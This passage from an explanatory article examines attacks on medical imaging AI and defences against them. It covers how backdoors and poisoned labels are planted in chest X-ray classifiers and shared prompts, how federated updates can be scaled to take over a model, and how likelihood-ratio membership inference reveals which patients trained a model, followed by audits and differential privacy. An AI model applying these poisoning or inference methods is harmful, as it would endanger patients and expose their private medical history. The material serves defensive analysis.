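In two of the six rows, the backdoor lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, which a hospital should notice if it knows how well a model without the backdoor performs. The attacker in *BAPLe++* also controls the training, as a contractor who delivers a finished prompt would, so these success rates don't apply to an insider who can only add images.

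In the same few-image setting, a simpler attack with a fixed, unoptimised patch succeeded 100 per cent of the time on one combination of model and dataset but 15 per cent on another. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found similar variation between triggers on ordinary photographs. A wave pattern was extremely effective at a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, while a random square had only middling success even at impractically high rates. The number of poisoned images an attack needs therefore depends on the classifier and the trigger.

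The best evidence that poisoning a tiny share of training images can work comes from outside medicine. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) achieved a 50 per cent success rate against a general image-and-text model by poisoning 0.01 per cent of its training data, roughly 300 pictures in three million. This makes a few hundred poisoned images a credible threat to large medical models of the same kind, provided the attacker can put the trigger on later images. None of these experiments used 250 poisoned images among a million medical ones.

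### Why ordinary tests miss the fault

As with the backdoored face networks, a test on held-back images without the trigger cannot reveal a backdoor, however many images it includes. A fault confined to one group changes the test result only slightly. Suppose the group accounts for 5 per cent of pneumonia patients and the classifier's miss rate for them rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The overall miss rate rises by only 2 percentage points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance or a slightly worse round of training. If the insider changed the labels before the developer set aside the test images, the test labels are false too, and the test counts the classifier's wrong answers as correct when they match those labels.

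AUC can fail to reveal the fault even when calculated for the group alone. Suppose two young patients with pneumonia score 0.7 and 0.6, and two without it score 0.3 and 0.2. If poisoning lowers all four scores by 0.2, the sick patients still rank above the healthy ones and the AUC remains 1.0, but at a threshold of 0.55 the classifier now misses both pneumonias. Kulkarni and colleagues found that, with 75 per cent false labels, the share of missed pneumonias among their youngest patients changed significantly but the AUC did not.

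Even a doctor who notices the missed cases could explain them without suspecting an attack. Classifiers often perform worse on groups with few training images. A new scanner can also change the brightness or noise of the images, and if it is in a clinic that mostly treats one community, the errors will be concentrated in that community. Accidental false labels are also common. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a review of attacks and defences, reports label noise as high as 30 per cent in some datasets, so 250 more wrong labels would not stand out.

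A hospital can distinguish some of these causes by running X-rays stored before the change through both the old and new versions of the classifier. If the new version misses pneumonias that the old one caught in the same files, the scanner did not cause those misses. It is much harder to tell whether the training data contained accidental errors or sabotage.

### How long the fault might last

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would take 6 to 12 months to discover the radiology attack, but their figures are inconsistent. They give 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems in general and "12-24+ months" in their conclusion, while their opening example goes undetected for years. They present the 6 to 12 months as an empirical finding in one summary paragraph, but state earlier that the time frames come from expert judgement. No such attack has been documented, so the estimates cannot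 be checked against real cases.

The delay in finding the fault would depend mainly on how many confirmed cases a hospital has and whether anyone counts them. Suppose the classifier used to miss 10 per cent of pneumonias in a group of patients and now misses 20 per cent. An auditor who knows the old rate needs roughly 85 confirmed pneumonias in that group for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. A hospital network with 100 such cases a month could find the fault within a month, while a clinic with two a month would need about three and a half years. The estimate of 6 to 12 months is plausible for a hospital between these two, but hospitals can't rely on it to decide how often to audit.

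### Poisoning a model that several hospitals train

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the shared model on its own images and sends the changes in the parameters, called an update, to a central server. In the simplest version the server averages the updates Δ from K hospitals of equal size:

new parameters = old parameters + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K

A dishonest hospital can label its own images falsely and train as usual, or it can invent an update. Suppose the shared model changes by the average of the updates from K hospitals. If the honest updates are small, a hospital can move the model by about v by sending K times v, since averaging divides its update by K. One hospital among 50 could use this method to replace the whole model with a backdoored one. Chang and colleagues list an experiment that poisoned federated models trained to find abnormalities in endoscopy images.

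Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of any one hospital. The server might cap the size of each update or take the median for each parameter. Suppose five hospitals propose to change one parameter by 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09 and −5.00. The median is 0.10, but the average is −0.92, almost entirely because of the fifth hospital.

These rules treat unusual updates as suspicious. If the fifth hospital is an honest children's hospital that proposes −0.40 because children's chests look different, the median is still 0.10, and the shared model learns nothing about children from that update. A looser rule that accepted −0.40 would also accept it from an attacker. The more the honest hospitals' updates differ, the harder it is to distinguish an attacker's update from theirs.

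Poisoning is hardest to defend against when the disease is rare. Abtahi and colleagues imagine one dishonest institution among 20 to 50 that makes a shared tissue classifier misjudge rare cancers. If only two of the institutions treat a particular cancer, taking the median of all the institutions' updates may discard what both have learned about it. If the server exempts both from the median and one is dishonest, only the other can contradict it.

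Many laboratory tests avoid this difficulty. *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, for example, spread its training images randomly and evenly across ten devices, so the honest updates should have looked alike. Success in such a test is weak evidence that a defence would work for a cancer centre, a children's hospital and a rural clinic together.

Updates can reveal patients' images, so some systems protect privacy by giving the server only the sum of all updates, which prevents it from taking a median. Abtahi and colleagues name robust aggregation as the main defence for their federated scenario, although they consider it inadequate against sophisticated attackers. It is still worth having because it stops the crude attack with an oversized update.

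Unless it is dishonest, the hospital where the poisoning happens has the best chance of finding it. Abtahi and colleagues describe a case in which 250 of the 20,000 samples from one of 50 institutions are poisoned, which is 0.025 per cent of all the data but 1.25 per cent of that institution's own. The institution's staff can also look at the images, which the central server has no access to.

### Records of where images came from

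Data provenance means keeping a record of who contributed each image, who labelled it and who changed it later. Like a digital signature, this record does not show that the data were correct. If an insider adds false labels as part of her job, the record of her work will still be valid. Provenance is therefore more useful after the poisoning is discovered, when the hospital can find everything she contributed, remove it and retrain the classifier.

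### Programs that search for poisoned images

For the radiology scenario, Abtahi and colleagues recommend checking the training inputs and looking for spectral signatures. The spectral signature method takes all images with one label, finds the direction in which the network's internal features vary most, and ranks the images along it. Poisoned images tend to fall at one end because they share a trigger. Tamang tested this method alongside activation clustering, which splits each label's images into two groups by their features and flags the smaller group if it contains at most 35 per cent of the images.

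Spectral ranking and clustering both did well on the tiny X-rays. With 1 per cent poisoning, the ranking had an AUC of 0.99 and clustering caught 99.6 per cent of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of ordinary pictures, both failed at 10 per cent poisoning. The spectral AUC dropped to 0.55 and clustering flagged none of the 50,000 pictures, although the backdoor worked 97 per cent of the time. The limit of 35 per cent probably explains the clustering result. The attack had moved 5,000 pictures into a class that already held 5,000, so the poisoned ones were no longer a minority. An attacker as discreet as the one in the scenario would stay far below that limit, but Tamang did not test rates below 1 per cent.

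These detectors also rely on the poisoned images having something in common. Falsely labelling one group's images adds no mark to them, and Kulkarni and colleagues leave defences against their attack to future work. Even images that contain a trigger may not form a separate cluster. Khan and colleagues found no such cluster in the image features of their backdoored models, possibly because part of the backdoor was in the text prompt.

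*Explainability Matters* showed that heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier, can expose a trigger. A radiologist who sees an empty corner highlighted has good reason to distrust the result. However, this works only on images that contain the trigger, and a fault confined to one group of patients would not produce a suspicious spot on the map.

### Disagreement between models

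Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models on the same patients and watching for unusual disagreement. For the radiology scenario, they would compare the current version of the classifier with the two before it and with other suppliers' products. A sudden rise in disagreement about one demographic group would prompt radiologists to review the cases. Abtahi and colleagues describe the scheme, called MEDLEY, as unvalidated. Nobody has measured how many alerts it would produce, how many would be false, or what it would cost to run.

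Comparing the classifier with a second one is well suited to finding a fault that affects one group, because the disagreements would accumulate with every patient. Kulkarni and colleagues show the value of such a comparison. Their poisoned network missed significantly more pneumonias in the youngest patients than a network trained on true labels did. Without the second network, an auditor would have found no significant gap between those patients and everyone else, even with 75 per cent false labels. An older, clean version of the classifier could also serve as the comparison, but an insider who added a few images before every update could gradually spoil all the versions.

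The models also have to be independent. Two suppliers may have trained on the same public X-rays or adapted the same foundation model. Khan and colleagues took a poisoned prompt and its trigger from one medical model, MedCLIP, and used them unchanged on another, BioMedCLIP. The backdoor's success rate fell by less than 10 percentage points, though the backdoor weakened considerably when transferred from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP. Two hospitals that download the same prompt could therefore get the same mistake from different models, and comparing the models' outputs would not reveal it.

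Repairing a prompt is possible but unreliable. Khan and colleagues trained a new prompt on clean images while also training it to differ from the suspect prompt. On the COVID-19 X-rays, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.6 to 5.1 per cent for MedCLIP, but only from 100 to 54.4 per cent for BioMedCLIP. They did not test the repair against an attacker who anticipates it.

### Audits by patient group

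An audit by subgroup compares the classifier's missed diagnoses across sexes, ages and other groups at the threshold the hospital uses. It has better experimental support than disagreement monitoring because it measures missed diagnoses, which rose in the experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues. The audit needs correct diagnoses from a source the insider could not alter, and records of each patient's group.

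An audit also needs enough patients in each group. Kulkarni and colleagues had only 50 test X-rays of people over 80 and drew no conclusions about that group. Splitting groups further, for example into women over 80, makes the numbers even smaller, and an auditor who checks dozens of small groups will find some apparent faults by chance. An audit would also miss a backdoor unless the trigger happened to appear in the audited images.

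Unlike the other checks, an audit is worth doing even if no insider ever attacks. A classifier that misses pneumonia in young women is unsafe for them whether the cause is sabotage, too few training images or a new scanner. The hospital can stop relying on it for those patients before finding out why it fails.

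## Finding out whether a patient was in the training data

Attackers can use membership inference to find out whether a person's images were used to train a classifier, even if nobody has poisoned it. Earlier studies of medical classifiers suggested that these attacks did no better than guessing, but those studies measured success across all patients together. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured success for each patient and found a small number whose presence in the training data an attacker could detect almost every time.

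### The likelihood-ratio test

The simplest membership test applies one threshold to every image. For example, the attacker might conclude that an image was in the training data if the classifier gives the correct diagnosis a probability above 0.95. This test makes errors because some images are easier to classify than others. A textbook case of pneumonia might get 0.98 from any decent classifier, while an unusual one might get 0.73 from classifiers that never trained on it and 0.88 from those that did. The test would flag the textbook case even if it wasn't in the training data, and would miss the unusual one even if it was.

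A likelihood-ratio test compares the classifier's confidence with what is normal for that particular image. The attacker needs a copy of the image and its correct label. He trains many reference models, half of them on data that include the image and half on data that don't. He then notes the probability p that each gives to the correct label and converts it to a logit:

φ = ln(p / (1 − p))

Probabilities from a good classifier bunch up just below 1. The conversion spreads them out, so 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. On this scale, the values for one image roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker calculates the mean and standard deviation of these values for the models that trained on the image (μ_in and σ_in) and for those that did not (μ_out and σ_out).

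Finally, he submits the image to the target classifier and calculates

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N is the height of the normal curve at the logit he observed. Suppose the two means are 2.0 and 1.0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73, and both standard deviations are 0.5. If the target classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, the logit is 2.2 and Λ is about 16. An answer like that is 16 times as likely from a classifier that trained on the image as from one that did not.

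The attacker decides that the image was in the training data if Λ exceeds a threshold, which he sets according to how many false alarms he will accept. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) justifies the method with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Under this lemma, no other test of the same measurement finds more training images at the same false alarm rate, provided the two fitted curves are right.

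Even a ratio of 16 may leave the attacker unsure whether an image was in the training data. If he previously put the chance at 50 per cent, he can now be 94 per cent sure that it was. If only one in a hundred of his images were in the training data, he can be only 14 per cent sure. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, object that researchers usually test the attack on equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training data, which makes its positive results look more reliable than they would be in practice.

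Researchers reran LiRA, the best-known likelihood-ratio attack, on ordinary pictures, traffic signs and shopping records. The attack was much weaker when the attacker had to set the threshold using only the 256 reference models he could train, and the target networks used standard techniques against overfitting. When at most 10 per cent of the records were training records, many more of those the attack identified as training records were not. None of the data were medical, so the experiment does not measure patients' risk, but it shows that an attack's measured success depends on how it is tested.

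### Two hundred classifiers for each collection

Researchers usually train one classifier and attack each record once. Each patient was either in the training data or not, and the attack guessed right or wrong. Researchers can learn very little about a patient's risk from one result, just as they can learn little about whether a coin is fair from one toss.

Knolle and colleagues therefore trained 200 classifiers on each of seven medical collections, using a different random half of the patients each time. Five of the collections contain images: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, retinal scans and skin photographs. The other two contain electrocardiograms and emergency department records. Every image was in the training data of about 100 classifiers and absent from that of the other 100, which gave two sets of logits for each image. From these the researchers calculated an AUC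 for that image alone:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The AUC is the chance that a classifier trained on the image gives a higher logit than one that was not trained on it. Subtracting the second logit from the first gives a difference that also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ_in − μ_out and variance σ_in² + σ_out². The formula gives the chance that this difference is positive.

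With mean logits of 2.0 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 0.5, the AUC is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. If training on the image had raised the mean logit by only 0.1, the AUC would be Φ(0.14), or about 0.56. Even with an AUC of 0.92, an attacker who accepted one false alarm in a thousand would need a logit above 2.55, which only 14 per cent of the classifiers trained on this image would produce. With a gap of 2.0 between the means, the AUC would be 0.998 and that share would rise to 82 per cent.

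The researchers gave a patient with several images the highest AUC among them, because a correct answer about one image reveals that she was in the training data. They also kept each patient's images together when they drew the random halves. In early trials they had drawn the images one by one and underestimated the risk for patients with several similar images, presumably because a classifier that had not trained on the chosen image would often have trained on another much like it.

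### What the average hides

Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.51 for 990 of the 1,000 patients in a collection and 0.99 for the other ten. The average is 0.515, and a developer who saw only that number would conclude that the classifier leaks almost nothing.

In all seven collections, Knolle and colleagues found that the attack did not do much better than guessing on all records together, yet a small group of patients was highly vulnerable. Researchers who distrust average scores often report how many training records an attack finds at a very low false alarm rate. This measure did not reveal those patients' vulnerability either, even at a rate of one false alarm in 10,000.

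An unusual image probably leaks more because nothing else in the training data can take its place. A network trained without one ordinary healthy chest X-ray can learn the same thing from thousands of similar ones, but if the developer leaves out the only X-ray with a rare deformity, the network has no other example of it to learn from. Knolle and colleagues cite theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman, who argued that a network sometimes has to fit such isolated examples closely to do as well as possible on new cases.

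Other research casts doubt on any list of vulnerable people from a single attack. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the records LiRA picked out at very low false alarm rates changed a good deal when they retrained the models, though the overall ranking of records was steadier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, ran three attacks on a collection of ordinary pictures and found little overlap between the training pictures that each one detected. A patient whom one attack misses may therefore still be exposed to another. Knolle and colleagues' method largely avoids the instability caused by retraining, because each score draws on 200 classifiers. However, they tested only likelihood-ratio attacks, so their scores don't account for differences between types of attack.

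### An attack on two public classifiers

LiRA can need more than 100 reference models, which few attackers would train. Knolle and colleagues also tried the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), which needs only one or two. They attacked two chest X-ray classifiers from TorchXRayVision, a public software library. One was trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital, and the other on MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their reference model was a third classifier from the same library, trained on a Spanish collection, so they did not have to train anything themselves.

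For each X-ray, the attack measures the target classifier's confidence relative to the reference model's, then compares the result with those for 500 other X-rays. In tests on 25,000 X-rays from each hospital, it reached an AUC of 0.61 against the CheXpert classifier and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR one.

These figures are hard to interpret because all the training images came from Stanford and all the images left out of training came from the other hospital. A classifier trained at Stanford may well do better on any Stanford X-ray, even one it never trained on, because the scanners are the same and the patients are similar. The attack may therefore have partly detected which hospital an X-ray came from. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the two sets and reply that a real attacker would also face such a difference. That is fair, but a Stanford patient would want to know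 whether the attack can distinguish her from other Stanford patients whose X-rays were left out, and this experiment does not measure that.

The researchers also report only overall scores for the attack that uses a single borrowed reference model. Their near-perfect results for individual patients come from classifiers trained on the same collection and in the same way as the target, with complete knowledge of which patients were in each half. A developer could easily meet these conditions, but an outsider rarely could. The paper shows that some patients' images leave a strong trace in the classifier's answers, but it leaves open whether someone with only one borrowed reference model could find those patients.

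### Larger networks and larger pictures

Most of the 200-model tests used small networks of about 1.5 million parameters and images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels to save computing time. Knolle and colleagues also tried larger networks on the skin photographs and calculated the share of images with an AUC of at least 0.95. The last column of the table converts those shares into numbers of photographs, out of the collection's 16,523.

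| Network | Picture size in pixels | Images with an AUC of at least 0.95 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (WRN-28-2) | 64 × 64 | None | 0 |
| Larger convolutional network (WRN-40-4) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 | 1,650 |

The biggest jump came between the last two rows, where the type of transformer stayed the same but the images had four times as many pixels. Finer detail may therefore account for much of the hundredfold rise, which the paper attributes to model capacity. If so, the tests on tiny images understate the risk from hospital classifiers, which normally use larger ones. Knolle and colleagues did not test images larger than 128 by 128 pixels.

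The result is more accurately described as one image in ten than as the researchers' "one patient in ten", because the skin collection has no patient identifiers and they treated every photograph as a separate patient. Some people may have contributed several photographs, which the random division into halves would then have split up. In the researchers' experience with other collections, that would make the attack look weaker than it is.

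On CheXpert, larger networks also leaked more, though the attack was generally less successful than on skin photographs. The transformers diagnosed chest X-rays less well than the convolutional networks, so a hospital would have little reason to choose them.

### Groups that appear too often among the most vulnerable

Knolle and colleagues then compared the most vulnerable 1 per cent of records in several collections with the whole collection. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable records as in the collection overall, and images of extremely dense breasts were about eight and a half times as common. The classifiers were trained only to grade breast density, without labels for suspicious findings, so the images with those findings must have stood out for some other reason.

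In the emergency department records, patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, appeared more than twice as often as expected. Black patients appeared 31 per cent more often than expected and cancer patients 18 per cent more often. Small groups tended to be over-represented, but the correlation with group size was weak to moderate, so size explains at most part of the pattern.

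The most vulnerable 1 per cent of records are selected by rank, so they are not all necessarily at serious risk. With a small network, some may have quite modest scores. The comparison also counts records instead of people, so one woman with many similar mammograms can count several times. Knolle and colleagues warn that differences in breast density probably distort the comparison between racial groups in the mammography collection.

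### What an attacker needs and what he would learn

TUM's *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), a summary by the university where Knolle works, lists what an attacker needs: access to the target classifier, the record he wants to check, and models of his own. Obtaining the record is likely to be the main obstacle. In these tests, the attacker had the exact image being checked and its correct label. Someone who has already stolen a hospital's X-rays and diagnoses gains little by learning that one of them was used to train a pneumonia classifier.

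As in the HIV clinic example, the attack becomes harmful when membership reveals something that the record does not. Knolle and colleagues point to a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer, so anyone in its training data has had cancer. Knolle told Physics World (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*) that the risk grows as the training group becomes more specific. Membership of CheXpert, by contrast, reveals only that someone had a chest X-ray at Stanford.

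TUM's summary gives the hypothetical example of an insurer that learns of a customer's past cancer in this way and charges her more. Neither the paper nor the summary reports that anyone has used such an attack against a real patient.

An attacker sometimes needs only part of a patient's record. When Knolle and colleagues blanked all but 20 of the 64 entries in the emergency records, leaving entries such as age, sex, complaints and vital signs, the attack generally became weaker but still worked very well on some patients. It also worked on some people when the attacker had only one of the 12 signals in an electrocardiogram. Knolle and colleagues did not run this kind of test on images, so it is unclear whether a cropped X-ray, or a different X-ray of the same patient, would be enough.

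Federated learning does not help here, because the attack needs only the finished classifier.

### A second audit, with a foundation model underneath

Hospitals can also build a classifier by keeping a foundation model's parameters fixed and training only a small final part, called a head, on the numbers the model produces for each image. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, applied the 200-model method to such classifiers. They sampled 15,000 patients each from CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14, and audited 10,500 from each sample. Every audited patient was in the training data of exactly 100 heads.

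They compared a linear head, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) head, which first combines the numbers in up to 512 intermediate units. The table shows the results for CheXpert, where the MLPs had 512 units and were trained for 30 passes through the data.

| Foundation model and head | Diagnostic AUC | Attack AUC, all records | Patients with an attack AUC of at least 0.9 (%) |
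|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.0 |
| BiomedCLIP, MLP | 0.731 | 0.698 | 2.9 |
| DINOv2, linear | 0.714 | 0.653 | 0.6 |
| DINOv2, MLP | 0.715 | 0.827 | 28.3 |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4 |
| RAD-DINO, MLP | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6 |

The MLP leaked much more than the linear head with all three foundation models and diagnosed no better. Longer training also increased leakage without improving diagnosis. After five passes through the data, the RAD-DINO MLP had an attack AUC of 0.694, the same as the linear head, and it diagnosed as well as it did after 30. RAD-DINO had seen CheXpert images during its own training, so Askari and Golnari regard its CheXpert figures as an upper bound. On the NIH collection, switching from the linear head to the MLP raised RAD-DINO's attack AUC from 0.692 to 0.810.

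A developer could therefore remove much of this leak by choosing a simpler head or stopping training earlier, usually with little or no loss in diagnostic performance. The main exception was BiomedCLIP on the NIH collection, where shorter training reduced the diagnostic AUC by about 0.02. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a network's loss on new data to its loss on the training data. They suggest using this ratio as a warning sign, since it takes little compute and requires no attack. But the ratio is an average, so a few patients could remain exposed even when it looks reassuring.

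### Demographic information and membership

A simple program can also use the numbers that foundation models compute from an X-ray to estimate the patient's sex, age and race (see the next section). Askari and Golnari checked whether patients whose demographics were easiest to estimate were also the easiest to identify as training members. On CheXpert, all 72 correlations passed a formal test of equivalence to zero, which required the confidence interval to stay between −0.1 and 0.1. On the NIH collection, six of 28 failed the test. All six concerned age, and in each, patients whose age was easier to estimate were slightly harder to identify as training members.

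The researchers then erased the demographic information that a linear model could read. The attack AUC for the RAD-DINO MLP barely changed, from 0.907 to 0.913. Erasure did reduce a disparity in missed diagnoses. Classifiers more often mistook ill patients for healthy ones when they were under 40, and with BiomedCLIP the gap between this group and the largest age group shrank from 17 to 5 percentage points. The erasure was incomplete, since a more complex model could still tell men's X-rays from women's almost perfectly with RAD-DINO. The experiment therefore shows that linearly readable demographics do not cause the leak, but it cannot rule out that the remaining demographic information contributes.

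Unusual patients were more vulnerable, including those with many or rare findings and those whose X-rays resembled few others. But these features left most of the differences in vulnerability between patients unexplained.

### Patients with many images

Askari and Golnari also criticise giving each patient the highest score among her images. Under that rule, the number of images accounted for 19 to 33 per cent of the variation in patients' vulnerability. When they used the average score or the score of one random image, the number of images accounted for at most 4 per cent, except with the RAD-DINO linear head, where it accounted for 14 and 11 per cent respectively.

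Much of the effect is a matter of chance. With 100 classifiers on each side, the measured AUC of an image that leaks nothing has a standard error of about 0.04 around 0.5. If these errors were independent, the highest of 18 such scores would average about 0.57. A woman with 18 harmless mammograms would then seem more exposed than a woman with one. (In reality the errors for similar images are probably related, which makes the inflation smaller.)

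Chance variation of this size cannot produce a score of 0.95, so the criticism does not overturn Knolle and colleagues' finding that some patients are highly vulnerable. It does undermine comparisons between patients with many images and patients with few. The highest score is a reasonable worst case for an attacker who has all of a patient's images and knows which one reveals that the patient was in the training data. For an attacker who has only one stolen X-ray, the score of a random image is a better guide to the risk.

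### Where the two audits agree and differ

Both audits found that more powerful networks leak more and that unusual patients are the most exposed. They differ on how well an average reflects the danger. In Knolle and colleagues' main tests, the attack looked harmless overall, while the overall AUC of 0.907 for the RAD-DINO MLP was alarming. High average attack success is therefore a good reason to worry, but some patients may still be exposed when the average is low.

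Askari and Golnari's result on demographic groups does not refute Knolle and colleagues' finding that small groups carry more of the risk, because the two studies measured different things. Knolle and colleagues counted how many members of each group were among the most vulnerable 1 per cent of patients. Askari and Golnari measured how easily a program could read each patient's demographics, and they adjusted for the size of the patient's group, which Knolle and colleagues consider part of the cause. Askari and Golnari also looked for a trend across all 10,500 patients, which could be close to zero even if one group were heavily over-represented among the 105 most vulnerable.

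Researchers disagree about whether protecting privacy must reduce accuracy. Knolle and colleagues call a trade-off inevitable, particularly for rare diseases, and on skin photographs larger networks did both diagnose better and leak more. Askari and Golnari removed a great deal of leakage, usually without losing accuracy. Their MLPs had apparently trained for longer than was useful, so some of the leakage brought no gain in accuracy. A developer should remove that part first, before deciding whether to give up accuracy for more privacy.

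### Differential privacy

A simpler head or shorter training makes the attack weaker on average but promises nothing to any particular patient. Differential privacy does make such a promise. A training procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two sets of training data D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of models that training might produce,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

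A small ε means the procedure would produce almost the same range of models with or without the record. δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Knolle and colleagues set it to one divided by the number of records.

Leaving δ aside, ε = 1 means that adding or removing one record can make any result at most e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely. An attacker who put the chance that a record was in the training data at 1 per cent could end up no more than 2.7 per cent sure. His AUC for that record cannot exceed

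e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

which is 0.73 for ε = 1, 0.95 for ε = 3 and 0.99995 for ε = 10. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) notes that medical imaging studies commonly count values below 10 as private. At the upper end of that range, this formula rules out almost no attack. Real attacks usually fall well short of the limit, and an analysis of the exact noise in the training can give a tighter one.

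Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how the network learns. In ordinary training, each image in a batch proposes a change to the parameters, called a gradient, and the network follows the average. Private training shortens any gradient gᵢ that is longer than a limit C and adds random noise to the sum:

update direction = (1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

where B is the batch size and the noise is proportional to C. A rare image tends to propose a large change. The limit caps its influence, and the noise hides most of what remains. A separate calculation adds up the privacy lost over all the training steps to give the final ε.

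When Knolle and colleagues trained classifiers this way, attacks on individual patients became weaker as ε decreased. At ε = 1, attacks on some patients still exceeded the limit, because the guarantee covered single records and these patients had more than one.

### Why protecting records is not protecting patients

The mammography collection has 360,159 images from 19,429 patients, an average of about 18.5 each. A guarantee for single records compares the training data with and without one image, but a woman who wants to keep her participation secret needs a comparison with and without all of hers. Removing one image can change the odds by a factor of e^ε, removing a second can change them by that factor again, and so on. For k images,

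ε for the patient = k × ε for one image

With 18.5 images per patient and ε = 1 for each image, the patient's worst-case guarantee is only about ε = 18.5. At that level, including the patient's images could change the probability of a given training result by a factor of more than 100 million, which is no practical protection.

Even this figure assumes that δ is zero. For k images, the same reasoning multiplies δ by k·e^((k−1)ε), so a δ of 1/360,159 becomes about 2,000. Because δ is added to a probability, any value above 1 provides no guarantee.

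This is the worst case, in which all of a woman's images push the network in the same direction. In most of the tests by Knolle and colleagues, no patient exceeded the single-record limit, so real attacks were much weaker than the calculation allows. But a guarantee is meant to cover every patient, including any exceptions.

The problem is smaller in collections with fewer images per person. MIMIC-CXR averages about 5.8 images per patient, CheXpert 3.5 and PadChest, the Spanish collection, 1.6. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, which used PadChest, states that its privacy guarantee applies to each image, not to each patient.

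A developer can protect patients by limiting how many images each may contribute. With at most four mammograms per woman, ε = 0.25 for each image would give her a guarantee of ε = 1, again ignoring δ. But the limit would discard at least 78 per cent of the collection. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, describes this approach. It also describes newer calculations that give a better guarantee for the same noise than multiplying ε by the number of images. Alternatively, a developer can combine all of a patient's gradients and cap the total. Knolle and colleagues conclude that stopping these attacks for everyone requires protection at the level of the patient.

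### What the protection costs

The main drawback of private training is lost accuracy, and the size of the loss depends heavily on what the network had learned beforehand. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network from five starting points on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. The table gives the network's average diagnostic AUC for five findings. The figures for ε up to 9 are averages of the published results for the five collections.

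| Starting point | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 | Loss at ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with labels | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.051 |
| The same, with private pretraining | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 | 0.073 |
| Web images without labels (DINOv3) | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 | 0.125 |
| Everyday photographs with labels (ImageNet) | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 | 0.178 |
| No pretraining | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.118 |

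Without differential privacy, the four pretrained networks performed almost equally well. With ε up to 1, the network pretrained on chest X-rays scored 0.153 higher than the one pretrained on everyday photographs. Pretraining on chest X-rays leaves a network less to learn from the protected images, so the noise reduces its performance less.

For that network, most of the loss came from adding any privacy protection at all. Tightening ε from 9 to 1 added only another 0.01 to the loss but made the formal guarantee far stronger. A developer who has a suitable starting point and accepts the loss at ε = 9 therefore has little reason not to use ε = 1.

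The best result, however, came from pretraining on chest X-rays of other patients, in the MIMIC-CXR collection, and ordinary pretraining gives those patients no protection. Private pretraining protects their images too. It lowered the AUC by a further 0.05 at ε up to 1, but the AUC was still higher than that of both networks that had started from non-medical pictures. All these guarantees cover single X-rays, so protecting all of a patient's X-rays together would probably lower the AUC more.

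Small hospitals would lose the most performance if their networks were not first trained on medical images. On a Vietnamese collection with only 12,000 training X-rays, the score of a network first trained on everyday photographs fell from 0.885 to 0.594 at ε up to 1, while the score of one first trained on chest X-rays fell from 0.943 to 0.905. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also cite a review of 74 studies, which found that medical models generally remained useful near ε = 10 but commonly lost accuracy near ε = 1, especially with small and varied groups of patients.

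None of these averages shows what happens to rare diseases. All five collections record the five findings tested, which include pneumonia and an enlarged heart. Private training limits what a network can learn from any single image, and there may be only a few images of a very rare disease. The patients who most need the protection could therefore also be those whose diagnoses it harms most. Knolle and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic, citing several studies in which strong privacy reduced accuracy only slightly. Knolle told Physics World that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted such tools.

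## What medical images reveal about identity and personal attributes

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about the people whose images trained it, but it doesn't protect against someone who learns about a patient from the image itself or from the numbers a model computes for it. For example, a hospital that shares chest X-rays for research may remove the names and hold back the radiologists' written reports. In *Cross-modal linkage risk in clinical vision-language models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone with a collection of reports could match a given X-ray to its report.

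### Shared embeddings

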